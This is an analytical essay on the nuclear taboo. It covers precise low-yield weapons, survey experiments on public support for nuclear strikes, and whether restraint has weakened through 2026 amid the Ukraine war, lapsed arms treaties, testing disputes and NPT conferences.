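Goddard and Larkin distinguish the taboo, under which any nuclear explosion in war is wrong, from noncombatant immunity, under which nuclear weapons are wrong because they kill civilians on a vast scale. Noncombatant immunity might therefore allow the use of a small nuclear weapon against a warship far out at sea. The dispute over the neutron bomb in 1977 and 1978 suggests that the taboo had some force of its own. This weapon released more radiation but less blast and heat, so it could kill soldiers with less damage to the towns around them. Protesters feared that it would make nuclear war easier to start, and President Carter did not deploy it. But people could share that fear for entirely practical reasons. McNamara had argued in 1965 against acquiring such weapons simply to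 break down the distinction between nuclear and conventional warfare, which was the clearest barrier to escalation.

The remaining mechanism is argument over norms. Goddard and Larkin criticize most studies for treating a norm as a fixed rule that either restrains people or does not. In practice, governments and campaigners appeal to several norms at once, including self-defence, and what counts as acceptable depends on which side persuades more people. This is Wiener's idea that a norm's meaning is always open to dispute, applied to nuclear weapons.

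### Precise nuclear weapons

Goddard and Larkin use low-yield, accurate nuclear weapons to show why these distinctions matter. The Minuteman III, the main American land-based missile, carries a 300-kiloton warhead and typically lands within 120 to 200 metres of its target. The newer B61-12 bomb has a guided tail and may land within five metres of its target. Its crew can set the yield to 0.3, 1.5, 10 or 50 kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons, so the B61-12's lowest setting is about a fiftieth as powerful and its highest more than three times as powerful.

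Accuracy can replace explosive power because the radius of a blast grows only with the cube root of its yield. A weapon that lands five times closer to a buried missile silo therefore needs roughly 1/125 of the yield to do the same damage, for example 2.4 kilotons instead of 300. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate that an American attack on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people with Minuteman missiles but perhaps as few as 700 with precise weapons. They warn that any nuclear weapon would still cause terrible destruction in a city, and that fire and radiation are hard to predict anywhere.

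| Mechanism | Effect of precise weapons | Nuclear use becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Both an attack and the reply to it would do less damage | More likely |
| Credibility | Enemies are readier to believe a threat to retaliate | Less likely |
| Taboo | None, because a small nuclear weapon is still nuclear | No more likely |
| Noncombatant immunity | The main moral objection weakens | More likely |
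| Argument over norms | Each side has new arguments | Uncertain |

American officials have used several of these arguments at once. In *The Great Unraveling*, Tannenwald quotes James Miller, who helped plan the modernisation of the American arsenal, as saying that limiting civilian deaths is "both a more credible and a more ethical approach". She calls this a paradox, because a weapon that is easier to defend morally is also more tempting to use. In a 2017 interview, James Cartwright, a retired general who had commanded American nuclear forces, asked whether precision made the weapons more usable and answered, "It could be."

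Even the prediction based on credibility is less reassuring than it looks. A country with weapons accurate enough to destroy an enemy's whole arsenal in a surprise attack may be tempted to strike, and the enemy may fire first for fear of losing its missiles. For this reason, some advocates of precise weapons also want the United States to promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

The historical cases give some reason to expect the taboo to hold, because Cohen's planners and the opponents of the neutron bomb both rejected weapons designed to limit harm to civilians. But almost nobody in government was then seriously trying to move the line they were defending. The argument over norms is the hardest to use for prediction, because it is compatible with any outcome, but it exposes a weakness in how campaigners make their case. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which won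 the Nobel peace prize in 2017, calls nuclear weapons the most destructive, inhumane and indiscriminate weapons ever created. Someone who favours precise weapons can agree with all of that and offer to replace the old warheads with discriminate ones. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter made a similar reply in the 1980s to American Catholic bishops who had condemned nuclear deterrence for relying on mass slaughter.

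Drones helped weaken the American norm against assassination, because officials could defend precise strikes as self-defence that respected noncombatant immunity. Goddard and Larkin think precise nuclear weapons could weaken the norm against nuclear use in the same way. Governments would then come to distinguish precise weapons from imprecise ones, rather than nuclear weapons from conventional ones, and would consider a 0.3-kiloton bomb permissible.

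## What survey experiments show about support for nuclear use

In November 1945, 53.5 percent of Americans approved of dropping both atomic bombs on Japan, and another 22.7 percent wished Truman had quickly used many more before Japan could surrender. *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble 2017) reports that by 2015 only 28.5 percent supported both bombings and 2.9 percent wanted more, while 31.6 percent would have preferred a demonstration over an unpopulated area. Some scholars took changes like this as a sign that ordinary Americans had accepted the nuclear taboo.

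Opinions about the atomic bombings of 1945 are a poor guide to what people would accept in a new war, because the anger of the time has faded and Japan is now an ally. Political scientists therefore use survey experiments, in which they describe an imaginary war to many people and randomly assign them to groups that see different versions of one detail, such as the number of civilians who would die. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, that detail caused the difference. These experiments measure only citizens' acceptance of a norm, not governments'.

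### A laboratory and a city

In *Atomic Aversion*, published in 2013, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans how to destroy a laboratory where al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon. Respondents could choose nuclear or conventional missiles, which would kill similar numbers of civilians, and the researchers varied the missiles' chances of success. About one in five people preferred the nuclear strike when both options were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the conventional missiles were only half as likely to succeed. People were averse to nuclear weapons, but many would set that aversion aside for a military advantage.

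Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, asked about bombing a city. They modelled the scenario, described in The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017), on Truman's choice in 1945. Respondents read a mock news article in which Iran answers American sanctions by attacking an aircraft carrier and killing 2,403 people, the death toll at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades, loses 10,000 soldiers and gets stuck. The president can continue towards Tehran, which would kill another 20,000 Americans, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender.

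Each group of respondents considered one kind of attack on Mashhad. Of those offered a conventional attack that would kill 100,000 civilians, 67 percent preferred it to the invasion. The share was 55.6 percent for a nuclear attack with the same death toll and 47.7 percent for one that would kill two million.

These figures allow a rough comparison of the norm against using nuclear weapons and the norm against killing civilians. The first two attacks would kill the same number of people, so the gap of about 11 points between them measures aversion to nuclear weapons themselves. The two nuclear attacks differ only in how many civilians would die, and twenty times as many deaths lowered support by only 8 points. In a 2017 interview with Stanford News, Sagan called the public's support for noncombatant immunity "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war".

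Sagan and Valentino also asked people whether they would support the president's decision to attack even if they would have chosen differently. About 59 percent would have supported either nuclear strike. At least one person in nine therefore preferred the invasion but would still have supported a president who killed two million civilians.

In another version, the United States could end the war by letting Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader at the time, remain as a spiritual leader without political power and with immunity from prosecution. Preble reports that 41.1 percent of respondents chose the deal and 40.3 percent still preferred to kill 100,000 civilians. Concern for American soldiers cannot explain the second figure, because the deal would have saved them too. The desire for retribution probably explains some of it. CISAC, the Stanford research centre where Sagan works, reports in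 its summary *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* that the prospect of killing more civilians seemed to make people more willing to see them as accomplices who deserved to die.

Preble gives two reasons why the results might not apply to other wars. Iran struck first in the scenario, and in a 2013 Gallup survey nine out of ten Americans viewed Iran unfavourably, a larger share than for China, Syria, Pakistan or North Korea.

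### Other countries

*Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) tested whether Americans were unusually hawkish, as some scholars suspected, by comparing them with citizens of Britain, France and Israel. Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons or kill civilians, the French and the Americans were about equal, and the British were consistently the least willing. In all four countries, a majority or nearly a majority supported a nuclear strike when it would work better than a conventional one, and support fell as the number of civilian deaths rose.

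In a Russian survey by Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco, by contrast, respondents would not support even a demonstration explosion in an unpopulated area. Since the explosion would have killed nobody, their refusal looks like an objection to nuclear weapons as such rather than concern for civilians. But they might also have feared how NATO would respond.

### Reminders of law and ethics

Charli Carpenter, who had criticised McKeown's evidence on torture, also doubted the Iran results. In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), Carpenter and Montgomery repeated one of the main questions with variations. UMass Amherst, where Carpenter teaches, reports that people were much less likely to approve of destroying the city if they were first asked to think about law and ethics. This held whether or not they knew the law or agreed with the norm. People familiar with the Geneva Conventions were also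 less likely to approve. Carpenter and Montgomery conclude that in a real war a majority would probably oppose such an attack.

Their study concerns saturation bombing, so it is better evidence about noncombatant immunity than about the nuclear taboo. Asking about ethics may also hint at the answer the researchers want, though the original article was not neutral either. It presented the destruction of a city as an option from the country's most senior officers, which suggests that the option is legitimate. *Breaking Bad* takes this criticism further, arguing that such experiments prime Americans to accept war crimes. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Americans Are Shockingly Willing to Kill Civilians?* (2019) makes a similar complaint about a later survey on North Korea. Respondents in that survey were asked to weigh the benefits of a preventive strike against various numbers of deaths, although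 such a strike would violate the UN Charter.

In a real crisis, people would hear from generals, lawyers, allies and protesters, which neither version of the experiment reproduces. The difference between the two versions' results shows that support for nuclear use depends heavily on whom people hear from first. The two pairs of researchers continued the argument in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, but they agreed that scholars should look for ways to strengthen such norms.

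### Soldiers, civilians and punishment

The psychologist Paul Slovic also repeated the Iran experiment in a 2020 study. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports that support for using the bomb rose steadily with the number of punitive domestic policies people favoured, such as the death penalty and the deportation of immigrants.

In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,957 Americans in the autumn of 2024. The sample had nearly equal numbers of men and women and of Democrats and Republicans. Respondents were told that finishing the ground war would kill 100, 1,000, 8,000, 20,000 or 40,000 American soldiers, or were given no number. Half considered a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and the other half considered one that would kill two million.

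When respondents were given no figure for American deaths, about one in seven chose the bomb. With 100 soldiers at risk, more than one in five did. With 40,000 at risk, support reached 50 percent for the smaller strike and 35.9 percent for the larger one. Sagan and Valentino found higher support, 55.6 percent, with 20,000 soldiers at risk. The samples and articles differed, so the gap does not prove that Americans have become more cautious, but it is a good reason not to treat any one percentage as the level of public support.

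The answers also do not fit a consistent weighing of lives. Until American deaths reached 8,000, support was about the same whether the bomb would kill 100,000 people or two million. In an extra test, support for a strike that would save 8,000 soldiers was lower if another 12,000 would still die than if no Americans would. Slovic and colleagues attribute much of this to psychic numbing, in which people feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. This complicates the claim in *Atomic Aversion* and *Kettles of Hawks* that people reason mainly from consequences, because someone who did so would be unlikely to ignore a difference of 1.9 million deaths.

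Slovic and colleagues measured punitiveness with eight questions, including whether respondents believed in Hell and whether "some people deserve to suffer". The most punitive third were almost five times as likely as the least punitive to choose a nuclear strike. Overall, 43.5 percent of Republicans and 20.6 percent of Democrats preferred the smaller strike, but among highly punitive people, about 47 percent of each party did. The researchers conclude that differences in punitiveness explain most of the gap between the parties. They may be right, but the index also includes views on abortion, guns and the southern border, which are among the main issues that divide the parties, so it may partly measure party loyalty.

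Women supported nuclear strikes more often than men whenever the article they read gave a number of American deaths, and less often when it did not. The women's comments suggest they were trying to protect the troops.

### How the options are presented

Respondents then learned that the military had proposed two targets in the Iranian city. Everyone could now choose between the ground war, a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and one that would kill two million.

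| Strike considered first | Support for it at first | Later support for the smaller strike | Later support for the larger strike | Later support for any strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 28.2% | 4.0% | 32.2% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 34.9% | 5.1% | 40.0% |

Marketing research describes a decoy effect, in which a clearly worse option makes another look better. For example, a cinema can sell more large popcorns by offering a medium one at nearly the same price. The study's published figures do not support Scientific American's description of the results, made before publication, as an example of this effect. Adding a deadlier bomb barely changed total support for a nuclear strike, whereas adding a less deadly one raised it by more than 12 points. One respondent who accepted the smaller bomb wrote "I hate that I'm thinking this way" and then compared it to a bargain.

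Both groups eventually chose from the same three options, but support for a nuclear strike differed by almost 8 points depending on which bomb people had considered first. With more than 1,200 people in each group, that difference is too large to be due to chance. An adviser who presented the most extreme plan first could therefore make a smaller attack easier to accept. The result also supports the worry that low-yield weapons make nuclear use more likely, although the smaller strike in the experiment would still kill about as many people as the firebombing of Tokyo did.

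Seeing the two bombs together had the opposite effect on a few people. Fifty-nine respondents who had first chosen a nuclear strike switched to the ground war, some because they no longer wanted to kill any civilians.

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, gave some people a list of nuclear options with different death tolls and gave others the same kind of list with "don't launch" added, Scientific American reports. More people declined to launch when they saw that option, and those who switched would otherwise have picked the option with the fewest deaths. Presidents can always refuse to launch, but Weiner thinks they may forget this under pressure, so she wants advisers to present refusal as prominently as any attack. This would take little effort and seems worth doing even if it had only a small effect on an experienced president.

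### Which arguments survive a reply

Most of these experiments gave people an argument or a fact without a rebuttal. In *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments* (2025), Sagan, Valentino and their colleagues presented competing arguments for and against nuclear use. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* reports that counterarguments largely cancelled the effect of most messages. The exception was the warning that an American nuclear attack would set a precedent and encourage others to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. It still reduced support after people heard the other side, while legal and moral arguments had much smaller effects.

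This need not contradict Carpenter and Montgomery. A reminder of the law may change people's minds when nobody disputes it but have much less effect once somebody replies that the attack will save American soldiers. If so, legal and moral norms would restrain the public most when leaders agree about them and least during a bitter argument over whether to use the bomb.

The result agrees with *Atomic Aversion*, which found that Americans who opposed using nuclear weapons did so mainly because they feared setting a precedent. It also agrees with Sagan's own explanation of why governments refrain from using them. The result would be more convincing if researchers who believe in the taboo replicated it.

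### From the public to the president

The people surveyed could not order a nuclear attack, and evidence about people closer to that decision is more reassuring. Reid Pauly studied the records of 26 wargames in which American officials and other experts in diplomacy and strategy acted out imaginary crises, mostly at the height of the Cold War. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents that had none. They worried about retaliation and about looking like warmongers.

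Wargames are hypothetical too, but the players were the kind of people who advise presidents, and they argued with colleagues at length, whereas a survey respondent reads one article and ticks a box. The main weakness of the wargame evidence is its age, since officials who remembered Hiroshima may have felt more strongly about the bomb than their successors do. Neither the games nor the archives can distinguish a taboo from a tradition of non-use.

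Public opinion can restrain a president who has no personal objection to using nuclear weapons, as Tannenwald argues it did with Nixon. This restraint depends on what the president expects the public to think, so a leader who wrongly believes that voters abhor nuclear weapons will hold back as much as one who is right. Surveys from the past fifteen years cannot show whether Nixon misjudged the voters of 1969, but a future president who read them might feel less constrained.

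Norms can also influence nuclear policy without going through public opinion. In *Creeds and Contestation*, Dill and Sagan (2025) find that the principles of distinction (between soldiers and civilians) and proportionality have shaped American nuclear plans since the United States stopped denying that the laws of war apply to nuclear weapons. They also find that widely held but unproven beliefs about what deterrence requires affect how the United States interprets both principles. Its unusual interpretations keep legally doubtful targets on its lists.

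### Which version of the taboo survives

Sagan and Valentino conclude that most Americans have internalised neither the nuclear taboo nor a strong norm of noncombatant immunity. That seems right if the taboo is understood as an absolute prohibition. In several experiments, about half of the respondents approved of a nuclear attack, and their answers changed with the number of soldiers at risk and the order of the options. People who had internalised a prohibition should be harder to sway. Given these results, it would also be unwise to count on voters to stop a president from using nuclear weapons, at least if the enemy attacked first and many American soldiers might die.

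A weaker norm does survive among the public. Americans prefer conventional weapons when they work equally well, and participants in the study by Slovic and colleagues chose the ground war about 70 percent of the time. People can accept a norm and still make exceptions to it, as nearly everyone does with the norm against killing. Tannenwald's account of the early nuclear norm also allows for such exceptions.

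Weiner tells Scientific American that anyone who relies on a taboo to prevent nuclear war needs to rethink. The warning is sensible, but the surveys provide little evidence about Tannenwald's central claims, which are about what American officials believed and how they expected the rest of the world to react. A survey of citizens in 2015 cannot show that McNamara was indifferent to the morality of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam, or that allied governments would tolerate their use today.

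Of the explanations for public reluctance to use nuclear weapons, fear of setting a precedent has the strongest experimental support. Leaders may not share this fear, since Eisenhower's advisers hardly mentioned precedent in 1953.

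## Whether nuclear restraint has weakened since 2018

Vladimir Putin has talked about nuclear precedent, though not as a reason for restraint. On 21 September 2022, he promised to defend Russia with every means it had and added, "This is not a bluff." Nine days later, as he announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions, he said the United States had "created a precedent" by destroying Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

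In *The Great Unraveling* (2018), Tannenwald argued that the rules restraining nuclear states were already breaking down. She treats them as several norms that can change separately, so states could abandon arms control or resume nuclear testing without becoming more likely to use nuclear weapons. The norms can also conflict. For example, a very firm norm against using nuclear weapons makes threats to retaliate with them less credible.

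### Use

Russia has suffered several setbacks in its war in Ukraine that might have led a government without inhibitions to use a nuclear weapon. In the autumn of 2022 its troops fled the Kharkiv region and abandoned Kherson, a city Putin had annexed weeks before. In 2024 Ukraine occupied part of Russia's Kursk region, and in 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed bombers built to carry nuclear weapons. William Burns, a former head of the CIA, has said there was a genuine risk of nuclear use in the autumn of 2022.

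Nobody outside the Kremlin knows why Putin did not use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Any one of three reasons might have been enough: American officials had threatened catastrophic consequences, China and India had objected, and a small nuclear weapon would have done little against troops spread along a very long front.

The United States and Russia have both loosened their written policies on using nuclear weapons. In 2018 the Trump administration declared that the "extreme circumstances" in which it might use them could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", and it ordered a low-yield warhead for submarines. Russia's 2020 doctrine allowed a nuclear reply to a conventional attack that threatened "the very existence of the state". In November 2024 Putin lowered that threshold to a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. Ukrainian troops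 were holding Russian land when he signed the change, and he did not use nuclear weapons to remove them. The new wording is therefore better evidence of what he wanted other governments to fear than of what he would do.

### Threats

A norm against nuclear threats may never have existed, because deterrence consists of such threats. But Russia's threats in 2022 were unusual in protecting an invasion and the land it had seized. They also contradicted Russia's 1994 promise not to attack Ukraine, with nuclear weapons or otherwise, made when Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory.

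Some of the criticism came from countries that Russia could not dismiss as enemies. In October 2022 India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told his Russian counterpart that neither side should resort to nuclear weapons. The next month Xi Jinping, meeting the German chancellor in Beijing, called on other countries to oppose the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, then agreed that "the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible". They repeated this in New Delhi in 2023.

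These rebukes did Russia little harm. Neither Xi nor Singh blamed it by name, and China and India went on buying its oil. Taken literally, the G20's sentence also condemns the deterrence policies of the United States, Britain and France, which endorsed it without changing those policies. Still, Russia accepted wording plainly aimed at its behaviour, and it did not claim a right to make nuclear threats.

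The threats continued. In 2023 Putin announced that Russia was moving nuclear weapons to Belarus. In August 2025 Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move closer to Russia in response to remarks by Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president.

In November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with their decisions. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, dismisses the statement as a recycled vow that Reagan and Gorbachev made in 1985. Russia had also endorsed it in January 2022, together with the other four recognised nuclear powers, and invaded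 Ukraine seven weeks later.

### Testing

North Korea is the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in 2017. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1996, has 188 signatures and, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), 179 ratifications. It is still not in force because nine of the states whose ratification it requires, including the United States, have not ratified it. Russia became one of the nine in November 2023, when it revoked its ratification but kept its signature, saying it was only matching the American position.

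In October 2025 Trump said he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so in many ways. Some listeners thought Trump meant nuclear explosions and others thought he meant missile flights, and statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clarify which he meant.

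In 2026 the United States accused China of setting off a very small nuclear explosion at its old test site, Lop Nur, in June 2020. It has also accused Russia of very small tests. *The CTBT at 30* (Daryl Kimball, Arms Control Association, 2026) says that the seismic data on the Chinese event are inconclusive and that nobody has independently confirmed the accusations. A state can hide a small test by "decoupling" it, or setting off the device in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that American researchers have imitated such a test with ordinary explosives to help them recognise a real one.

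If the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty were in force, inspectors could visit a suspicious site at short notice. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed such an inspection in Namibia. The United States has helped to block these inspections by not ratifying the treaty, although they could be the best way to check its accusation against China. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, told Kommersant that he was alarmed when states contemplated a return to testing.

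Nobody in this dispute rejects the norm. The US government treats secret testing as an offence, and Trump presents American tests as a response to other countries' tests. This makes restraint conditional, like the contributions in Fehr and Schurtenberger's experiments, where players felt obliged to give only as much as they expected others to give. Under such a norm, a false belief that others are cheating can do as much damage as real cheating. Kimball expects that an American test would set off a chain of tests elsewhere. In October 2026, however, he said that no state was yet openly violating the treaty.

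### Treaties that limit arsenals

The decline is clearest in limits on intermediate-range missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. For years the United States accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile, and Russia accused the United States of violations too. The treaty ended when the United States withdrew in 2019. Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024, and in August 2025 it dropped its promise not to be the first to deploy such missiles.

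The INF Treaty ended because one side responded to a violation in the only way it thought would work, which was to abandon restraint itself. This punishment destroyed the rule, as in the illustration of two states deciding whether to arm. In Panke and Petersohn's theory, by contrast, norms die when nobody punishes violations.

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake agreement to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

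When the six months ended, Kommersant reported that no dialogue was taking place. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. Each side's account favors itself. In an interview with the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026), Russia's envoy in Geneva blamed American policy. In September 2026 a Kremlin spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). RIA Novosti reported that in November the American ambassador to NATO left open the possibility of a new treaty covering all nuclear powers.

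China refuses three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. But it is growing quickly, from about 300 warheads in 2019 to about 600 in 2025, which gives American planners a reason not to accept limits agreed with Russia alone. Bilateral limits no longer fit a three-way competition, a situation close to Panke and Petersohn's condition of a precise norm in a changing environment.

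The loss of these treaties doesn't necessarily mean that a norm was lost, since the two governments may never have thought they ought to limit their arsenals, only that doing so was useful while the other did the same. Tannenwald argues that the agreements were more than a bargain. In her view, when both sides agreed in 1972 to leave themselves almost undefended against missiles, they also established that nuclear weapons were for deterrence and not for fighting. The United States left that agreement in 2002. If she is right, the loss of the treaties removes one way governments taught each other what the weapons were for.

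### Proliferation and the attacks on Iran

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main uranium enrichment sites, which were under international inspection. The day before Israel's first attack, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. In March, American intelligence agencies had reported that Iran was not building a weapon.

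One can describe the attacks as enforcing the norm against proliferation or as abusing it. Two nuclear-armed states attacked Iran, which had no nuclear weapons and belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). One of them, Israel, has never joined the treaty. Tannenwald calls such uneven treatment "normative inconsistency", and her 2018 example was the leniency shown to India and Israel compared with Iran and North Korea. As in the whaling dispute, a punishment that seems to serve the punisher may weaken support for the rule. The attacks also left inspectors with less information. Iran suspended cooperation with them in July 2025, and in the following months they could not verify what had happened to its highly enriched uranium.

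The attacks dominated the NPT's review conference, which ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the last draft stated that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on this language. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the draft to the delegates because he saw no consensus.

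The 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) Review Conference was the third in a row to fail. The United States had objected in 2015 to a proposed conference on weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and Russia had objected in 2022 to wording about the Ukrainian nuclear power plant it occupied. Viet called the third failure "disastrous for this regime". Russia's foreign ministry said it was no tragedy, according to RIA Novosti. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes more narrowly that these conferences should not concentrate on regional quarrels. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, observes that the divisions remained six months later.

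Goodman's reading seems closest to the evidence. Delegates throughout the conference affirmed the treaty and argued about how it applied to Iran and Ukraine. A final document is a poor measure of the norm, since no new nuclear state emerged after the 2015 conference failed to agree on one. The number of nuclear states has stayed at nine since North Korea's first test in 2006. The more serious danger is that governments will see that Iran was attacked when it had no bomb, while North Korea, which has one, has not been, and will conclude that a bomb deters attack. A government that drew this conclusion would have good reason to hide it for years.

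### The ban treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its members to possess, use or threaten to use them, is still gaining support. Its first review conference closed in New York on 4 December 2026. Parke (2026), who leads the campaign behind the treaty, counts 101 signatories and members in *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review*, including states that have signed but not ratified. Parke reports that they promised to "challenge the dangerous fallacy of nuclear deterrence". *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (Arete News, 2026) reports that the members also agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear tests, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

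No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, so it is better evidence of how widely the norm is accepted than of how it would hold under pressure. The Japanese campaigner Kawasaki (2026) reports that the declaration lists as alarming a growing reliance on nuclear weapons, moves to deploy new types, and talk that makes proliferation seem normal. Kawasaki sees an example in Japan. As the United States develops a new nuclear cruise missile, some Japanese politicians want to revise the principles under which Japan has refused since 1967 to make or possess nuclear weapons or allow them into the country.

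### Erosion or reaffirmation

Tannenwald warned in 2018 that states were making nuclear weapons legitimate again in their security policies. Developments in treaties and doctrine since then have largely supported her. The Economist's *Russia's invasion of Ukraine has eroded the nuclear taboo* argues that the taboo itself has weakened too. Battistelli and Farruggia (2025) agree in *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo*, citing evidence that German and Dutch opinion has moved from opposing to accepting nuclear weapons stationed in their countries.

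Battistelli and Farruggia's own survey is more reassuring. In January 2025 they asked 802 Italians to choose between two statements. Eighty-one percent said that nuclear weapons are fundamentally different from other weapons and always wrong to use, while 10 percent said that they are only more powerful and sometimes appropriate. Battistelli and Farruggia think such questions measure detached opinion, whereas experiments with mock news articles measure how people feel when they imagine a war. That would explain why the two methods give such different results. A single survey cannot show a trend, so this one neither confirms nor refutes their claim of erosion.

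The opposing view is that threats are a poor measure of the nuclear taboo. World Politics Review's *The War in Ukraine May Actually Be Strengthening the Nuclear Taboo* describes a discussion at which scholars agreed on this point, though they disagreed about much else. Lauren Sukin argued that only use breaks a norm of non-use. Rebecca Gibbons added that deterrence has always depended on threats. On this view, the rebukes of 2022 matter more than the threats, because a threat gives other governments an occasion to say what they will not accept. This fits Jurkovich's test, which identifies a norm by how others shame those who violate it.

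The argument is right that a threat does not break the norm against nuclear use, but it is less convincing as evidence that the norm became stronger. Governments that had opposed nuclear use for decades repeated their opposition, and there is no earlier threat of the same kind to compare their reaction against. Threats can also work without anyone using a nuclear weapon. Fear of escalation made Western governments slower to send Ukraine tanks, long-range missiles and aircraft, and other nuclear states may have noticed that effect.

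The norm against first use of nuclear weapons has outlasted New START, even though New START had inspectors and numerical limits and no treaty binds any nuclear power to the norm. Tannenwald explains that liberal theories of international relations predict the opposite, that norms last longer when institutions and inspectors support them. One possible reason the norm has held is that breaking it would be a single unmistakable act, whereas states can let an arms treaty lapse without doing anything.

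### What a successful attack might do

*How Durable is the Nuclear Weapons Taboo?* (Gibbons and Lieber 2018) argues that how a violation would affect the norm against nuclear use depends on why states obey it. If they think nuclear use is wrong, a violation should horrify them and may make them more determined to uphold the norm. If they hold back because they expect nuclear use to bring more harm than benefit, an attack that seemed to benefit the attacker would remove their reason for restraint. The paper compares the nuclear norm with the norm against bombing cities, which governments affirmed before the Second World War and abandoned during it, and concludes that the nuclear norm is much more fragile than most analysts think.

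A simple calculation shows the difference between the two motives. Suppose a government expects to gain 100 from a nuclear attack that works and to lose 200 from one that fails, through retaliation or isolation. Let q be the chance that it works, and M the weight the government gives to its own moral objection. It attacks if

100q − 200(1 − q) > M

which is the same as q > (200 + M) / 300. With no moral objection, the government needs to think that the attack has more than a 67 percent chance of working. With M = 40 it needs more than 80 percent. If both kinds of government start by putting the chance at 10 percent, both hold back, and an observer can't tell them apart. Now suppose that some other state uses a nuclear weapon, wins its war and escapes serious punishment, so that both raise their estimate to 75 percent. The government without scruples attacks and the other does not. The numbers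 are invented, but they explain why decades of non-use reveal little about how the norm would survive a violation.

The comparison with bombing supports part of this. Britain turned to bombing cities when its leaders hoped it would work, although early raids achieved little, so the appearance of success may be enough. But the limits on bombing were weak from the start and failed during a total war, while the nuclear norm has lasted more than eighty years. Anyone who copied a successful nuclear attack might also face an enemy with nuclear weapons. And the collapse of the limits on bombing was not permanent, since in 1977 governments wrote a ban on attacking civilians into a protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

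The survey experiments make the argument more worrying when it is applied to the public. The objection to nuclear use that best survived a rebuttal was a strategic one, the fear of setting a precedent. That fear would lose much of its force if a first use brought victory without retaliation. The harm to the norm would probably depend largely on how the weapon was used. A small weapon that destroyed a remote air base and ended a war would harm the norm more than the destruction of a city would.

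### Signs of decay before any use

Kutz's account of how norms die suggests that the first signs would appear when officials begin to discuss an option they used to ignore. Most of these discussions are secret, so outsiders have to rely on governments' public statements and visible preparations.

| What to watch | What would suggest decay | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Justifications | Leaders defend first use as useful, not as a last resort | Putin cites Hiroshima as a precedent but still says that nuclear war must never be fought |
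| Rebukes | Only the threatened state and its allies object | China and India objected in 2022 |
| Preparation | Armies train to use nuclear weapons early in an ordinary war | Russia rehearsed the use of battlefield nuclear weapons in 2024 |
| Exceptions | Governments call some nuclear weapons acceptable because they are small or precise | By 2018 a former Pentagon official had defended such weapons as more ethical and as a more credible deterrent |
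| States without the bomb | Leaders ask to host or build nuclear weapons | Poland's president asked to host American ones, and Japan is debating whether to admit them |

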